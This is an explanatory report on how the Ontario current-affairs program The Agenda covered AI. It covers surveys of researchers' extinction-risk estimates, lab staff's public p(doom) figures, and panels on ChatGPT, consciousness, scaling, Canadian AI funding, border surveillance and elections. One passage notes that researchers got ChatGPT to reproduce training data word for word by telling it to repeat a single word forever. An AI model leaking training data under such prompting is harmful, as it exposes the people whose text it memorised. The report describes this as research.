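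Critics also suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because the questions seemed to assume a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answers in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, so committed worriers probably don't account for that figure.

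AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 results remain the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used them in November 2026 to compare researchers with AI models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so there was little consensus for either Harris or Domingos to cite.

### What most researchers think

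Domingos said that most AI researchers do not think AI poses an existential threat. The surveys support this if "threat" means a likely outcome. But 58% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and many people would call a 5% chance of extinction a threat.

Domingos has better support from a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. Grace puts the response rate at only 4%, and naming one worry as the greatest does not rule out others. Still, the survey suggests that extinction was not most researchers' main concern.

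The same survey also undercuts Domingos's claim that most researchers worry more about needless restrictions. Only 4% mentioned regulation, whether too little or too much, and 1% feared that progress would slow. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% thought faster progress would be best for humanity and 35% preferred slower progress. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

Harris and Domingos also disagreed about who worries most about AI. Harris said concern was stronger closer to the top laboratories, while Domingos said the most "hysterical" people were the furthest from using AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates of them. That could be because the arguments are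 persuasive, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

Several people from the laboratories have since given high estimates in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Klainerman lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak publicly, so their views may not represent those of laboratory staff in general, and some observers took Hubinger's post for marketing before Anthropic's share sale. But all three have worked at companies that build the most advanced models, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't explain their alarm.

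## AI on the program after ChatGPT: misinformation, investment, borders and elections

The Agenda aired at least two other panels on AI in the months before its May 2023 debate. One, about ChatGPT's effects on society, featured Gillian Hadfield, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a well-known critic of large language models. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *ChatGPT is a "game changer" for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the discussion and is dated 31 January, so the panel aired within about two months of ChatGPT's release.

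This is very likely the discussion that TVO posted online with chapters on misinformation, plagiarism, jobs and regulation. TVO's description names only Marcus, for calling this AI's "Jurassic Park moment". But the university's account confirms that he was on the panel.

### Misinformation and plagiarism

The three guests agreed that ChatGPT was powerful but didn't understand language as people do. Gopnik compared it to a library of information and thought whether it can think was the wrong question. Marcus said it gave an illusion of understanding while making up facts and misreading simple things, and he wanted it to carry a warning label.

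Marcus also expected people to use it to spread false stories on purpose. A label would do little to stop this, since a propagandist wouldn't pass it on to readers. Better comprehension wouldn't help either, because a model that understood its readers could write more persuasive lies. The main objection is that false stories were already easy to produce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued later in 2023 that the hard part is getting people to see and believe them, which a text generator doesn't make easier.

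Hadfield had addressed plagiarism on a business channel in December 2022, saying that ChatGPT synthesizes text instead of copying it and that the people who wrote the source material should share in the benefits. The first point is mostly right, but in late 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, in some cases by telling it to repeat a single word forever.

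For schools, Hadfield recommended that students and teachers learn to use the system, and said that they would also need ways to detect its writing. OpenAI released a detector on 31 January 2023, but in the company's own tests it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

Hadfield already advised the company whose product she was assessing on The Agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT is a game changer for artificial intelligence*. She told viewers not to let the risks "drown out" the advances, though she also wanted regulation to keep up with the technology. Her connection to the company doesn't make her wrong, but viewers needed to know about it, and the law faculty's account doesn't mention it.

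### Whether ChatGPT is conscious

The other panel, "Is ChatGPT Conscious?", had aired by February 2023, when Mind Matters announced it in *Robert J. Marks Appears On "The Agenda"* (2023). Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, appeared with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. The most detailed account is *The Agenda - Is ChatGPT Conscious?*, a summary by someone who worked for Tegmark.

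Marks compared language models to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. People outside think someone in the room understands them, but the person is only matching symbols. The usual reply is that the person is part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't.

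Marks also noted that Alan Turing had proved some problems impossible for any algorithm to solve, and he said consciousness, love and creativity were beyond machines too. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Turing's best-known example is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. People can't do that reliably either, and the proof has no bearing on love or creativity unless someone first shows that these are not computable.

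Mitchell agreed that current models weren't conscious, partly because they had no complex model of themselves as agents in the world, but she admitted nobody had a rigorous test. She thought a machine could in principle understand as people do if it experienced enough of the real world. Tegmark distinguished intelligence (the ability to accomplish goals) from consciousness (subjective experience). He thought consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not what it is made of, so future machines would almost certainly have it. In his view, behaviour alone can't show whether a machine is conscious, so researchers have to look at its internal processes. That is reasonable, but researchers don't agree on which processes to look for.

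Tegmark then gave a 50% chance that machines would kill all humans within the next few decades. That is ten times the median in the surveys of AI researchers, and the summary includes no calculation behind it. Mitchell found the estimate a bit pessimistic and wanted more attention to people misusing machines. Marks thought such fears were the latest in a long line of worries about technology. Tegmark didn't think the danger depended on consciousness, since an unconscious machine can do just as much harm. He cared about consciousness because he would want any machines that replaced people to be able to experience beauty.

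This exchange took place before Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released its pause letter and before Hinton left Google, so The Agenda was discussing extinction again before either event made it major news. Tegmark and Mitchell took opposite sides again at a Toronto debate in June, Tegmark alongside Bengio and Mitchell alongside LeCun. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* introduces that debate.

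### Whether AI had hit a wall

Marcus returned in April 2024 to discuss whether AI progress was levelling off. TVO lists no guest opposing him, so viewers probably heard the other side only through the host's questions.

Marcus had been making this case since his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which he told Communications of the ACM was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Scaling means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 11% each time the computing power grew tenfold. Each further 11% cut takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so the returns on spending diminish even if the pattern holds.

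Marcus doubted that these scaling laws would hold. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he compared them to Moore's Law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades and then arguably slowed. He also doubted that better text prediction would lead to reliable reasoning, and wanted to combine neural networks with older, rule-based AI. Some evidence supported him in April 2024, when GPT-4 was more than a year old and several companies had matched it but not clearly surpassed it.

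The replies Marcus quotes from 2022 are mostly mockery. LeCun wrote that AI-assisted cars "aren't hitting walls", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". The release of GPT-4 a year after the essay was a better rebuttal, because it was much more capable than the models Marcus had criticized.

Progress since the 2024 interview has strongly contradicted Marcus. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. His doubt that size alone would be enough has held up better, because Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms.

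### Canada's C$2.4 billion plan

In April 2024 the federal government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, and The Agenda held a panel on it, probably "Is Canada Falling Behind in AI?". TVO asked whether Canada had any advantage over its neighbours, whether its companies were doing enough to embrace AI, and whether embracing it too quickly might have a downside. The guests were Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and the Vector Institute; Kristina McElheran, also of Rotman; and Krista Jones of MaRS, a Toronto innovation hub. TVO's description doesn't include their answers.

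The argument that Canada had an advantage in AI rests on its research. The country had three national AI institutes and many graduates, and in October 2024 Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The counterargument is that few Canadian businesses used what the researchers had invented, and American companies had hired many of the inventors. *AI in Canada*, a podcast by the bank RBC from the week of Hinton's prize, says the country leads in research but lags in adoption.

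The second half of that description is less certain than it sounds. About 6% of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada in mid-2024 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past year. In a US Census Bureau survey that February, about 5% of American businesses reported using AI. The American survey covered only the previous two weeks, which would lower its figure, so we can't tell from these numbers which country was ahead. They suggest that most companies in both countries had barely started using AI.

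About C$2 billion of the federal money was for computing power. The adoption funding that TVO highlighted, for fields such as health care and agriculture, came from a C$200 million program that also supported start-ups. More computing power helps a laboratory or start-up that can't afford enough chips, but not a furniture maker with no staff who know how to use AI. In his books, Agrawal has argued that the largest gains come when organizations redesign how they work around AI. That redesign is slow, and subsidizing chips doesn't speed it up much. McElheran's later research is relevant to TVO's question about moving too quickly, since it found that American manufacturers often became less productive at first after adopting AI.

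An item from the same month, "How Ontario's AI Sector Performs on Global Stage", had a more favourable premise. TVO billed it as a look at what had made Ontario "a top global destination" for AI research, investment and talent, taking for granted much of what the panel was supposed to debate.

### Borders, elections and rival powers

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, came on the program to discuss a 2024 book about migration and AI. According to TVO's *How Artificial Intelligence is Watching Borders*, Molnar argued that countries were doing profound harm to people by using AI-driven technology to secure their borders. Surveillance can cause harm when migrants take more dangerous routes to avoid it. Samuel Chambers and colleagues found in 2019 that, after the United States put up surveillance towers in southern Arizona, the locations of human remains shifted towards routes outside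 the towers' view.

Those towers predated most of the AI in Molnar's book, so the harm came from surveillance itself and the policy behind it. AI could worsen that harm by letting the same number of agents watch far more land. A border agency might respond that better sensors also help rescuers find people in trouble, but TVO's description lists nobody to make that case.

In *Can American Democracy Stare Down AI?*, Cory Alpert discussed AI in American politics during what TVO called a "tumultuous election year", evidently 2024. Alpert had co-founded a political consulting firm and was studying AI's implications for democracy at the University of Melbourne. TVO's description doesn't give his conclusions. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters had already received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The federal communications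 regulator later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, US$6 million.

AI fakes don't seem to have flooded that year's elections, though. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major votes of 2024. This is only weak evidence for Simon and his co-authors against Marcus, because Meta had an interest in a low number, fact-checkers can't count the fakes they miss, and the figure covers one company in one year.

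Paikin also hosted a panel on whether technology had become the new battleground between great powers. The guests were George Takach, who wrote *Cold War 2.0*; Rachel Ziemba of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Bessma Momani, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo. Takach's book presents AI as one of the technologies that will decide a contest between democracies and autocracies. Marks had similarly said on the consciousness panel that an adversary would win the AI race if the West didn't.

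The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, with mixed results. The restrictions didn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a model in January 2025 that rivalled some of the best American ones. But DeepSeek's founder had named the chip ban, rather than money, as the company's main problem.

### How the coverage changed

The surviving listings are too patchy after 2020 to show whether AI came up more often after ChatGPT's release, but they do show a change in how the program approached it. Between 2018 and 2020, the program mostly presented AI as a tool Erin Kelly used to measure public opinion and forecast elections. By 2024, TVO was presenting it as something that might disrupt elections. The program's coverage of AI tracking also moved from a virus in April 2020 to migrants four years later.

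In November 2017 the program asked how to develop AI responsibly. In April 2024 it asked the investment panel whether Canada was ahead, whether its companies were adopting AI fast enough and, last, what harm AI might do. At least two panels discussed extinction in the first half of 2023, but none of the surviving 2024 descriptions mention it.

The question about art hardly changed. In 2018 it was whether AI would be a rival or a tool for artists. In April 2024 a Grade 10 student named Xavier asked how AI would affect the creative arts, and TVO posted at least two answers. Janal Bechthold, a film and television composer, talked about how artists might adapt, though that advice is useful only if enough paid work remains. Valentine Goddard, founder of the AI Impact Alliance, also answered, but TVO doesn't summarize what Goddard said.

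The guests changed more than the questions about art did. The 2015 panel included two people who built AI systems, Bengio and Manuela Veloso. After ChatGPT, the known guests were mainly professors of psychology, law, physics and management, along with authors and consultants. A few, such as Mitchell and Pedro Domingos, were computer scientists. None of the known guests worked full-time at a company that trained leading language models, though Hadfield came closest as an adviser to OpenAI. Viewers heard plenty of criticism and analysis of these systems but little from the people building them and deciding when to release them.

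Hadfield is also the only AI researcher from Toronto or Montreal with two confirmed appearances on the subject, both in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Bengio has one, from 2015, and Hinton has none, though he may have been interviewed in 2016. Agrawal, McElheran, Jones and Goddard each have one. Among guests from elsewhere, Marcus appeared twice, and Kelly, whose company was in Ottawa, appeared far more often than anyone else.

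AI was largely absent from the program's farewell. *Explore every episode of the podcast The Rundown* lists 46 Agenda items dated from 30 May to 28 June 2025, and none has AI in its title or description. The retrospective panels covered subjects including social media, climate change, inequality and medicine. AI may still have come up, particularly on the medicine panel, which also discussed breakthroughs that experts expected in the coming decades. Most of these panels looked back to 2006, and ChatGPT was less than three years old, which may be why AI didn't get its own panel.
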